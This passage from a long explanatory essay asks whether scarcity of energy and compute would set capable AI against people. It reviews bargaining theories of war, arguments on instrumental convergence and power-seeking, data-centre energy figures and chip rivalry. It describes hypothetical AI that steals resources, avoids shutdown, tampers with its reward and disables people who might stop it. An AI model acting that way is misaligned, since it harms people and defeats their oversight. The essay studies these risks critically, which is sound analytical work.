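None of these obstacles is itself a shortage. Suppose the resource shrinks from 100 to 50 while the chances of winning stay even. If war destroys a fifth of the resource, each side expects 20 out of 50 from fighting, which is still 40 per cent, so the range of acceptable shares for A doesn't change.

War may instead have a fixed cost, since ammunition costs the same whether the prize is large or small. If each side has an even chance of winning and loses 10 by fighting, a shortage that cuts the resource from 100 to 50 lowers each side's expected gain from war from 40 to 15, or 30 per cent of what is left. The range of shares that both sides would prefer to war then widens from 40–60 per cent to 30–70 per cent, so the shortage makes a deal easier.

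But a shortage can also raise the total value of what remains, as it may with oil when buyers have no substitute. In the table, war always costs each side 10. The last column shows how overconfident the two sides must be to rule out a deal, measured by how far their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Value of the resource | Each side expects from war | Shares for A that both prefer to war | Overconfidence that rules out a deal |
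|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 30–70 per cent | 40 points |
| 100 | 40 | 40–60 per cent | 20 points |
| 200 | 90 | 45–55 per cent | 10 points |

Even when the value of a resource doubles, both sides still prefer some deals to war. Peace is more fragile, though, because a smaller mistake or first-strike advantage is enough to prevent a deal. This is a reason to worry more about a shortage that raises the value of an oil field than about one that leaves farmers with nothing worth stealing.

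### When there is too little for both to survive

The result changes if each side needs a minimum amount, say 30, to stay alive. With 100 to share, A and B can both survive. With 50, no division keeps both alive, since a side that takes 30 leaves the other only 20. War would leave the winner with 40, so a side that fights has an even chance of surviving. A side offered less than 30 would die if it accepted, so it is better off fighting.

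Powell's coin toss is possible here too. It gives each side the same chance of survival as a war and leaves the winner richer than a war would. But the loser would have to starve to death to keep the agreement, so it would be extremely hard to enforce.

Slightly more of the resource has the opposite effect. With 70 to share, an even split gives each side 35 and keeps both alive, whereas a war would probably kill one of them. In this model, need therefore makes peace more attractive as long as the total is at least 60. Below that, there is too little for both sides to survive, and need makes war much more likely. Having much less than they would like doesn't have the same effect if both sides can still survive.

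Even when there is enough for both sides, a very unequal balance of power can leave the weaker side with too little to live on. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war over 100 units of a resource, and would lose the equivalent of 10 units by fighting. A won't accept less than 80, which leaves B with at most 20. If B can't live on 20, it may as well fight, even though it will probably lose. Whether people and AI would both have enough therefore depends on how much the stronger side would concede, as well as on the total supply. Goldstein sets the most lopsided cases aside, because the stronger side would risk little by fighting.

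Few real groups have such a clear threshold. When a country runs short of food, some people, usually the poorest, may die while others have enough. The country may also be able to import food or feed less of it to livestock. Hungry people often leave or become too weak to fight, as Homer-Dixon expected of migrants without a state's support. The example shows how a shortage could make war rational, but such cases are probably uncommon.

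### A bad year and a poor country

The timing of a shortage matters as well as its size. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009) note in *Economic Shocks and Civil War* that poor countries have more civil wars and that civil wars tend to follow a fall in income. Researchers often explain both patterns by saying that poor people give up less when they fight. The paper's model supports this explanation for falls in income, but not for lasting poverty.

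A temporary slump reduces what people give up by fighting this year but hardly affects the value of controlling the country in later years. Lasting poverty also reduces what the winner can take.

In an invented example, two groups each earn 100 this year and expect to earn another 300 in total over all future years. A group that attacks by surprise has a 55 per cent chance of winning. Fighting destroys half of this year's income, and the winner takes everything else, including the loser's future income.

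| Situation | Value of peace to each group | Value of a surprise attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 100 + 300 = 400 | 0.55 × (100 + 600) = 385 |
| Income halves for one year | 50 + 300 = 350 | 0.55 × (50 + 600) = 357.5 |
| Income halves permanently | 50 + 150 = 200 | 0.55 × (50 + 300) = 192.5 |

The groups gain from attacking only during the temporary slump. A transfer of money between them can't remove this incentive, because each would need at least 357.5 to prefer peace and they have only 700 between them. They may therefore fight even if both know all these figures. During the slump, the small advantage of striking first is enough to rule out every deal.

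Uncertainty makes fighting more likely. If neither group knows exactly how bad the economy is, each may suspect that the other has more reason to attack. In *Mutual fear and civil war* (2008), Chassang and Padró i Miquel describe groups that weigh their fear of an attack against the income they would lose by fighting. Fear may then lead a group to strike first in a year when it would otherwise have preferred peace.

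The model fits the evidence that falling farm prices help start civil wars. Ciccone found this evidence to be stronger in sub-Saharan Africa than in poor countries generally. The model does not explain the link between lasting poverty and war, which requires other explanations, such as weak government.

### Is scarcity a separate cause?

Hendrycks's textbook also uses the bargaining model, but it treats "inequality and scarcity" as causes of conflict outside bargaining theory. Most of its evidence is about crime. Unequal incomes and education predict violent crime, and Americans in households earning less than $15,000 a year are three times as likely to be victims of violent crime as those in households earning more than $75,000. Violent crime also falls when a country's economy grows.

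These findings are weak evidence about war. Crime differs from organised fighting between groups, and the figures for American households show who suffers violence but not why people start it. The findings also concern poverty and inequality more than a shortage of any particular resource.

Hendrycks explains the link with crime partly by relative deprivation, the feeling of having less than other people, however much one has. He argues that this feeling, and conflict with it, could persist even if AI made most goods abundant, because people soon get used to what they have and would still compete for status. He is clearly right about status, since people can't all outrank each other, but they can compete for it without violence. He also cites Say's law, the economic idea that supply creates its own demand, to argue that abundance reliably turns back into scarcity. This argument is weaker,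 because producing more goods gives people more income to spend but doesn't necessarily make them want more than the economy can supply.

Resentment adds another cause of fighting to Fearon's account. Suppose A and B both feel entitled to 55 per cent and would rather fight than accept less. No division will satisfy both, even if they agree about who would win and could trust each other. Because the cause is their sense of what they deserve, they would have the same problem with ten times as much to share.

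A shortage, by contrast, seems to lead to war mainly by creating or worsening obstacles to a deal. The American oil embargo of 1941 gave Japan's leaders the same reason to fight early as B in the river example, because Japan would have been weaker later. A country short of grain or fuel also has a reason to hide how little it has left, which makes its threats harder to judge. If there is too little for both sides to survive, neither can be trusted to accept the smaller share.

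Whether rivals fight therefore depends not only on whether there is enough for both, but also on whether they can agree on their chances of winning and enforce a deal. Treaties and courts can prevent a war without increasing the supply of the resource. If neither side trusts the other, they may fight even when the supply grows.

### Groups that do not act as one

Fearon treats each side as a single rational actor, but he thinks other causes of war also matter. One is that leaders can enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and civilians suffer the losses. In the original example, each side lost 10 by fighting. If each leader personally bears only 2 of that loss, the range of acceptable deals shrinks from 40–60 to 48–52.

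Leaders may also lose more from peace than from war, as with the Rwandan officials who stood to lose their posts under the Arusha Accords. A model that treats each side as a single government would leave out this conflict between the country's interests and those of its rulers.

Leaders also reason badly. If an opponent refuses to back down, a rational leader should consider that the opponent may be stronger than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had drawn this conclusion during a crisis. Their overconfidence may therefore come more from poor judgement than from a lack of information about the other side. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems trained on human decisions might give more weight to whether an action is socially acceptable than to its consequences, in which case the rational model would describe them poorly too.

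The model is also better at explaining what makes war possible than at predicting which disputes will lead to war. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not sufficient. Governments always have secrets, and no world authority can enforce their promises, yet most disputes between them end without war. Gartzke compares explaining why a particular dispute led to war with explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

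## Why a capable AI might seek resources

The bargaining model explains why two rivals might fail to divide something they both want, but it assumes that they want it. An AI system has no hunger and no children to feed, so the claim that capable AI will seek resources without a natural limit needs a separate argument. Its supporters argue that AI would seek resources because they are useful for other goals.

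### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the first well-known version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He uses "drive" to mean a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract it, and he thinks acquiring resources is one such tendency.

Omohundro argued at a conference in 2008, and in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work) help with almost any goal. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. It needs computing power to choose its moves, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against theft, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The goal gives it a reason to trade instead only where trade works better. His later essay *Rational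 agents have universal drives* (2013) lists ways to get resources from others, from trade and manipulation to theft and murder.

The robot is dangerous because it maximises expected utility, which means it chooses whatever has the best average result by its own standards, weighted by probability. Omohundro expects advanced systems to become maximisers of this kind because otherwise they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without getting anywhere better. A system that can rewrite its own software has a reason to remove such inconsistencies.

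In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned Omohundro's idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He combined it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (one an agent pursues for its own sake). For example, a highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom is less sure than Omohundro that intelligence removes every inconsistency, since an agent with slightly incoherent beliefs loses little if nobody is around to exploit them.

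Bostrom argues that an AI without rivals could still use extra resources to think faster, keep backup copies of itself or build defences, even though it would lack common human reasons for accumulating wealth, such as gaining status or attracting a partner. Getting them would also become easier as technology improved. A single space probe that could copy itself might eventually settle much of the reachable universe, so even a small benefit could justify launching it. But he makes exceptions for agents that lack such technology, and for those whose rivals have already claimed everything within reach.

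Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom appeals to human wars. Their argument also doesn't predict violence, since an AI that buys electricity is acquiring resources as much as one that steals it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is more cautious, claiming only that resources could become useful to an AI as a means to its goals, depending on the system and the constraints on it.

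### An agent that is indifferent to people

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the world into regions. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of every region and chooses the plan with the highest total value.

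Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, so what happens there does not itself change the total value the agent achieves. Using only resources from elsewhere, the agent can achieve a value of 100. If it also collects energy from the people's region, it can achieve 110, and the collection yields at least as much energy as it uses, as solar panels eventually do. Every optimal plan then includes taking something from that region.

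A little concern for the region doesn't protect it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent will still take resources from it if

value elsewhere with the region's resources > value elsewhere without them + D

where D is the largest difference that events in the region could make to the agent's total. If D is 5, then 110 is greater than 105 and the agent takes the energy. If D is 20, the inequality fails, and the agent may leave the region alone.

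The agent would also leave the region alone if collecting its resources used up more than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely on Earth, where each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They add that plentiful energy elsewhere in space wouldn't protect people, because the agent could take that energy and Earth's too. The agent would trade with people only as long as it gained more by trade than by force. They accept that trade could usually be the better option unless the AI were much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

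The theorem guarantees only that the agent will take some resources from the region, which could mean putting up one solar panel. To prove a result closer to total destruction, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world in which each region is a row of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy and spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible outside the people's region. They prove that it will burn every bit in the people's region, or all but one, provided that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits.

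The agent strips the people's whole region only if it still has something left to improve elsewhere. Suppose the region has ten bits and there are only three 0s outside it. The agent burns three of the people's bits and uses the energy to change those 0s to 1s. It then has nothing to gain by taking the other seven bits, though it has no reason to protect them either.

The model also treats any rivals who plan and retaliate as predictable features of a region, and it assumes the agent can find the best plan however complicated the world is. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits. The model gives good reason to think indifference is dangerous in an extremely capable maximiser, but it doesn't show whether a real AI would be such a maximiser.

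### Power as an average over many goals

Other researchers have tried to show that most goals favour gaining power. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues represent a goal as a reward function, which gives every state of the world a score. They define the power of a position as the best reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. A position is therefore powerful if it would be a good starting point for many different goals. The philosopher David Thorstad examines the paper at length in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

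For example, suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and then settle permanently in room A or room B. The rewards for being off, in A and in B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off has the top reward in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other four, so staying on is the better choice for two-thirds of the possible goals. The average reward is 2 for being off and about 2.67 for the better of the two rooms, so staying on gives the robot more power.

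Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose one position offers every option that another does, plus more, after relabelling the states if necessary. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make the first position more powerful as make the second more powerful. Being switched off leaves an agent with only one state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would take resources from others if they care about the distant future.

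### How much would it pursue?

Thorstad mainly objects that defenders of convergence move between three claims without distinguishing them. The weakest is that resources and power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents will pursue them. The strongest is that many will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want to rule the world. Thorstad likes to be paid, and money would help him with most of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

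The argument about AI and scarcity holds only if capable systems seek resources without a natural limit, which is close to the strongest claim. Omohundro's robot would do so because its designers gave it only one goal. An AI with several goals might stop much sooner.

Thorstad makes three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. The first is that resistance to being switched off mainly explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, and doesn't show that an AI would try.

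His second objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has four states and the robot's other choices are still rooms A and B, a dream state gets the top reward in four out of six cases. By the same reasoning as before, most goals now favour Dreamland, which would imply that designers could make AI safe by adding enough dream states. If this seems absurd because a clever agent would see all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, in the original argument as well.

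Thorstad's third and most serious objection is that an agent wasn't necessarily likely to have a rearranged version of its goals. Thorstad values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he had an even chance of becoming one. His upbringing made one arrangement far more likely than the other, and training could do the same for an AI.

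Defenders can reply that training often goes wrong. Thorstad describes an AI agent trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He accepts that errors like this will happen but doubts they would be extreme enough to support the defenders' argument in systems that have learned from a vast range of human writing. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds.

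This answer is weak evidence, because a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else. Observing AI agents when resources are actually short is a better test. But Thorstad is right that the theorems don't cover how training shapes goals, and an estimate of how likely an AI is to seek unlimited resources has to account for that.

### Useful to have, but worth the trouble?

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. He also imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to hoard resources, the milk would arrive later.

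One reply is that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources at much lower cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. He is only partly right, since a better engineer can build the same power station with less labour and material, whatever else it wants. But acquiring resources would still take some labour and material, and would delay the AI's original task.

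Gallow then supposes that nobody knows anything about the AI's desires, and treats them as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that rationality alone would make such an AI somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He does not find that it would be more likely than not to acquire resources. He thinks these tendencies give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

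Defenders of convergence can object that Gallow's results for one-off decisions leave out the reason people and machines gather resources, which is to use them in later decisions. Gallow also studies sequences of decisions, and that is where he finds the tendency to keep more choices open. He insists that having more choices isn't the same as having more resources or power, though they may overlap. More choices take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them.

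In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) comes closer to defending the original idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. Suppose extra energy would let an agent improve its chances of success whatever its goal. Tarsney proves that any expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others would then choose the extra energy if it gave up nothing to get it.

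Gallow had already dismissed results like this as trivial, because free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his result implies more than wanting free things. An agent that would certainly benefit from the energy would also accept some risk or sacrifice to get it, although the result doesn't establish how much.

The harder problem is that real choices usually involve trading one kind of power for another. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can either rule out one of them, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome.

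| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three of the four are good) | 100 per cent | 83 per cent |
| Hard to please (one of the four is good) | 33 per cent | 50 per cent |

The easy-to-please agent should rule out the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent should promote the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power for every goal. To predict the choice, we need to know something about what the agent wants, but the convergence thesis was supposed to let us make predictions without knowing that. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may often fail to predict what an AI will do.

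He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would suit both agents that are easy to please and those that are hard to please. Most maximisers would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well or the attempt had serious downsides. We could infer much less from convergence in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody could hope for such power.

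This exception connects the first premise of the scarcity argument to the last, that people would lose a conflict with AI, because an AI has the strongest reason to seek unlimited power if it expects to overpower everyone else. Goldstein applies theories of war only to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Tarsney's case for power-seeking is much weaker for those systems, so the first premise has the least support where the history of war is most relevant.

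One agent can also have power without leaving less for others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so polite that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, but only if they care about the same resource.

### Goals that can be satisfied

Whether an AI would always seek more resources depends on its goal. A goal is satiable if, beyond some amount, extra resources do not help achieve it, and insatiable if more resources always help, even slightly.

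Suppose a country has 100 units of electricity and its people need 60. One AI system runs the trains, which takes 10 units. Another designs medicines, and each extra 10 units halves the gap between its score and a perfect 100. A third makes one paperclip per unit. The table shows how well each system does by its own standard.

| Units of electricity | Trains (score out of 100) | Medicines (score out of 100) | Paperclips (number made) |
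|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 75 | 20 |
| 50 | 100 | 96.9 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |

Electricity isn't scarce in the train system's case. The system needs 10 units and people need 60, which leaves 30 spare. If developers ran ten such systems, there could be a shortage, but building more power stations would solve it. The paperclip system would want more electricity even if the country had a million units. Scarcity is a shortage relative to what people or agents want, so an agent that always wants more makes every useful resource scarce. The premise that there is not enough for both AI and people would then be true at any level of supply.

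The medicine system also gains from every extra unit, but very little after the first 50. If it loses the equivalent of 0.1 points for each unit of electricity it uses, it will stop at about 61 units. A goal can therefore be insatiable in theory and still lead to limited demand, as long as taking more has some downside for the agent. Designers could create that downside by charging the system for electricity or by giving it some concern for the people who would go without.

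Bostrom shows how an AI could keep seeking resources even when its goal looks limited. An AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips might make them and be 99 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It could then use more resources to check. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first raises its confidence to 99.9 per cent and the second to 99.99 per cent. A strict maximiser would go on checking for ever if checks had no drawback. But if it considered each check as bad as losing even 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it would stop after two.

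Another remedy is to change how the AI chooses between plans. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed that agents could "satisfice", accepting any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. An AI that needed to be only 99 per cent sure would put its paperclips away without checking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this may not be safe, because building a powerful maximiser to do the job is also a good enough plan.

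Goals that can be fully satisfied can also require enormous resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a speculation by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous then-unsolved problem about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. Its goal would be complete once it had a proof, but it could use up the planet before then.

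Expected utility theory doesn't require goals to be insatiable. The train system is consistent, so Omohundro's claim that AI will become more rational doesn't show that it will want ever more electricity. Whether it does depends on which goals developers give their systems and which ones the systems learn. "Make as much money as possible" has no limit, unlike "keep the trains running tomorrow." If a system has several goals and one is insatiable, the system can always use resources its other goals don't need to pursue that one. But if it gives the insatiable goal little weight, a modest concern for people could outweigh it.

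An insatiable AI might still prefer a deal to a war. In the earlier bargaining example, each side expected 40 out of 100 units from fighting, so a paperclip maker would accept 45. The train system would have even less reason to fight once it had its 10 units. But a system that had no use for fewer than 70 units would choose war, because its opponent would never concede more than 60, while winning a war would leave it with 80.

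## Energy and computing power: how scarce, and for whom

The second premise of the argument is that AI and people need the same resources and that there isn't enough for both. An AI with an insatiable goal would make any resource scarce, but today's AI systems use only a small, though fast-growing, share of the world's electricity. For now, conflicts over shortages are mostly between people. Much more powerful AI could change that, but scarcity might still not be the main danger.

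### How much AI uses

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). That was about 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a figure from the agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The data-centre total includes those that store email and stream films. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50 per cent.

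The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity use and 465 TWh more than in 2025. By comparison, it expects the world's electricity use to grow by 2,100 TWh in the two years from 2025 to 2027, with industry, electric cars and air conditioning among the main reasons.

AI's energy consumption has kept rising, even though the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, because more people use AI and they use it for more demanding work. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as writing a short answer.

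Forecasts for 2030 differ a lot. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, Ostrovsky (2026) calculates that AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts (GW) by the end of the decade if current trends continue. All of American industry averaged 120 GW in 2025. The IEA's forecast of 950 TWh works out at an average of 108 GW for all the world's data centres combined, AI or not. The agency thinks equipment shortages make faster growth less likely in the next few years, but it sees more room for it after 2030.

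Computing capacity is growing faster than electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The estimates for the sites can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

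Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold a year. Computing capacity has grown faster mainly because newer chips do more computation per watt.

Even so, developers can't get as much compute as they want. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and data centres wait a long time for connections to the grid. These are all shortages of equipment rather than of energy itself, and manufacturers and grid operators can relieve them, given a few years.

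### Who pays for the power

A data centre can hurt households without causing a blackout, by raising their electricity bills. Whether bills rise depends on the grid's spare capacity. Suppose a grid costs 1 billion dollars a year to run and delivers 10 TWh, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of demand.

| Situation | Yearly cost | Electricity delivered | Average price |
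|---|---|---|---|
| No data centre | $1.0 billion | 10 TWh | 10 cents |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 12 TWh | 8.3 cents |
| Data centre requires new lines and power stations | $1.4 billion | 12 TWh | 11.7 cents |

(The example ignores fuel.) In the last case, regulators could still protect households by charging the extra 400 million dollars to the data centre.

The American evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by Ostrovsky, found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices. In states with many data centres, such as Virginia, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76 per cent higher than a year earlier, and an independent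 market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame the regional grid operator's poor forecasts, since Texas also has many new data centres and its prices rose much less.

The shortage is also concentrated in a few hours of the year. According to Ostrovsky, American grids could provide 76 GW of spare capacity if data centres partly shut down at peak times, reducing their annual energy use by only 0.25 per cent. This equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year. Doing so must be hard, or operators would already do it, but the estimate suggests that better scheduling could solve much of the problem.

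### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that all but one of the results went against data centres. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 MW, about a fortieth of the New Carlisle site's capacity, and five others banned data centres altogether. A Wisconsin community will require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

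Opponents worried about the electricity, water and land the sites use, and about noise from cooling systems and generators. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes an organiser in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Mahoney also connects the votes to an older fight over industrial pollution in Black neighbourhoods, particularly in Memphis. Nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply near the Colossus 1 data centre there after Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines.

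Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so the votes probably took place where opposition was unusually strong. But dislike of data centres extends beyond those towns. In a poll the month before, 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building them.

Some of these complaints are about scarcity, as when residents fear for their water or their bills. Others, such as complaints about loud generators, would remain even if electricity were unlimited. Residents and companies settle both kinds of dispute through elections, planning rules and electricity regulators, and no AI system is a party to them. Small towns have turned away some of the world's richest companies, which they could not do without laws that bind both sides. The IEA reports attacks on data centres in conflict zones. Like many attacks on waterworks, these show that armed groups hit valuable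 infrastructure, not that they went to war over it.

### Rivalry over chips

States also compete for compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. According to Epoch AI, the American company Nvidia could legally sell chips designed for the Chinese market from late 2022 to October 2023, and again from about February 2024 to April 2025. These chips made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's sales in those periods. Sales of another chip, the H200, to China were due to follow in 2026.

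*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, supports the controls. It estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, has an AI site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

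Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028.

The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips, much as it cut off Japan's oil in 1941, so the Chinese government can blame a rival for the shortage. But Japan was using up its oil reserves and had no good substitute, whereas the chips China already owns keep working and its factories can make weaker ones. So far the two governments have fought over chips with trade rules and subsidies. The risk of war could grow if either government came to believe that a lead in AI would soon give the other lasting military control,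 because rivals who expect such a shift in power have a reason to fight before it happens.

### From power stations to the Sun

Current shortages are a poor guide to how much energy a far more capable AI could find. The IEA says 13 exajoules is 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, meaning the energy that reaches users, so the total is about 430 exajoules a year. That is an average of 14 terawatts (TW), or 14,000 gigawatts.

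| Flow of energy | Average power | Compared with human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 TW | 0.4 per cent |
| Food energy that keeps 8 billion people alive | 0.8 TW | 6 per cent |
| All the energy people use | 14 TW | 100 per cent |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 TW | 12,000 times as much |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion TW | 27 trillion times as much |

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and nearly all the rest passes into space. On this scale, there seems to be plenty of energy for both people and AI.

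Steady growth could still use up even these amounts quickly. If data centres' consumption kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would pass today's total human energy use in about 35 years and equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 95. That rate is unlikely to last. In *The future of growth*, Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation of a limit on the growth of human energy use. But anyone who argues that energy is plentiful because the Sun is so large has to explain why an AI's consumption would stop growing.

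Heat would become a problem long before energy ran out, because almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Suppose an AI ran fusion reactors on Earth that produced 1 per cent as much power as the sunlight reaching the planet, or 1,740 TW. Spread over Earth's surface, this is about 3.4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At ten times that level, much of the planet could become too hot for people to live on, even though energy was still plentiful.

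### Competition for every joule

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives one reason why an AI's consumption might not stop growing. The argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that increase the numerical reward it receives. Cohen and Hutter explain the argument in an article in The Decoder.

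In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera sends that number to an AI as its reward. In all the AI's experience, the reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera sees, so the AI can't tell which of them determines it. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, and from then on the AI tries to control what the camera sees.

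The AI would then want the camera to see a 1 for ever. It could always use more energy to make this slightly more certain, for example by protecting the camera from asteroids or from people who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the AI "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". In an interview with the magazine Motherboard, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*, Cohen said that finite resources make such competition unavoidable. He said he would be very unsure what would happen if resources were infinite.

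Finite resources alone don't set an AI against people. An AI that needs ten units of electricity to run the trains can share a finite supply with people indefinitely. In Cohen's example, the AI competes with people because it can never fully secure its goal and is able to take what it wants. It would also have a reason to disable people even if it had all the energy it could use, because they might unplug the camera.

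The example also assumes that training produces an AI that plans far ahead, cares about the reward itself rather than what the reward was supposed to measure, and is willing to experiment. Cohen and colleagues discuss designs that could avoid the problem, such as AI that ignores the distant future or imitates people, though they have concerns about each. The argument is a good reason not to build an extremely capable reward maximiser, but it is much weaker evidence about what other kinds of AI would do.

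### Would an AI spare Earth's sunlight?

In 2024 Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. In his MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors. The AI would give up 0.000000045 per cent of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

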